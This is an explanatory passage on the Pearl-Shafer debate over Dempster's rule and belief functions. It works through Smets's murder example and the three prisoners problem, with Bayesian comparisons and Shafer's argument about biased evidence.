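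Smets's betting probabilities avoid the jump in this story, since they give Paul a probability of 0.5 both before and after he learns the filling. Smets also defended a belief function that violates the principle. In his example, as Pearl reports it, one of three potential killers will commit a murder, and each independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. Nobody knows how the killer will be selected. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three choose guns. Smets justified this value by imagining that someone who prefers knives selects the killer after seeing the weapons. But if we know that the killer is selected before the weapons are chosen, the probability of a gun is 0.2 whoever is selected, and Pearl sees no way for a belief function to use that knowledge.

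### The three prisoners

Three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, know that the prison will execute one of them and free the other two. Each has a one-third chance of execution. A guard knows who will be executed but may not reveal Art's own fate. Art persuades the guard to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

If Bob is condemned, the guard has to name Carl, and if Carl is condemned, the guard has to name Bob. If Art is condemned, the guard may name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. The belief function therefore puts one third of its mass on each prisoner being the condemned one, and leaves the guard's choice open in Art's case. When the guard names Carl, Carl's third drops out, and normalisation gives Art and Bob one half each. If the guard had named Bob, Art's belief that he will die would also have risen from one third to one half.

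A Bayesian needs the probability g that the guard would name Carl if Art were condemned. The probability that Art will die is then

g/(1 + g)

This probability is one third if the guard chooses evenly, and can be anything from 0 to one half. Dempster's rule gives one half, which requires g to be 1, so it again treats the source as certain to give the report it gave. The rule does the same when the guard names Bob, although no guard can be certain to give both answers. Pearl adds that the belief and plausibility of Art's death are both exactly one half, which gives the false impression of precise knowledge about the guard. Betting probabilities don't help, because they also rise from one third to one half.

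Shafer replies that the story began as a puzzle about ordinary probability. A Bayesian also gets one half by conditioning on "Carl will go free" instead of "the guard said that Carl will go free". In his view, both calculations fail because the guard's information is biased. The guard leaves Art among the possible victims whatever the truth is. Dempster's rule requires that the pieces of evidence interact without systematic bias, so it does not apply. Shafer adds that Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument either without evidence about how the guard chooses.

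In his rejoinder, Pearl imagines that Art asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and they all name the same prisoner. This would be very unlikely unless the other prisoner was the one condemned, so Art should feel much safer. With ten guards who choose independently and evenly, his probability of dying falls to 1 in 1,025. The belief function stays at one half however many guards he asks. Pearl thinks any reasonable assumption about how the guards choose is better than ignoring it. He also asks Shafer for a test that would exclude the three prisoners problem without excluding most practical uses of the rule.

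Shafer's point about bias explains the three prisoners but is less convincing for the sandwich, because Mary tells Paul the filling whatever it is, and her answer has nothing to do with the coin. Shafer admits that if we know every possible answer will raise a belief, it is strange that the belief is not higher to begin with. He explains this by saying that once a model leaves some probabilities unspecified, even a fixed plan for what we will learn does not guarantee unbiased information. For the pump with the unknown controller, this would mean that an engineer could plan to read the label, read it correctly, and still not know whether Dempster's rule applies.
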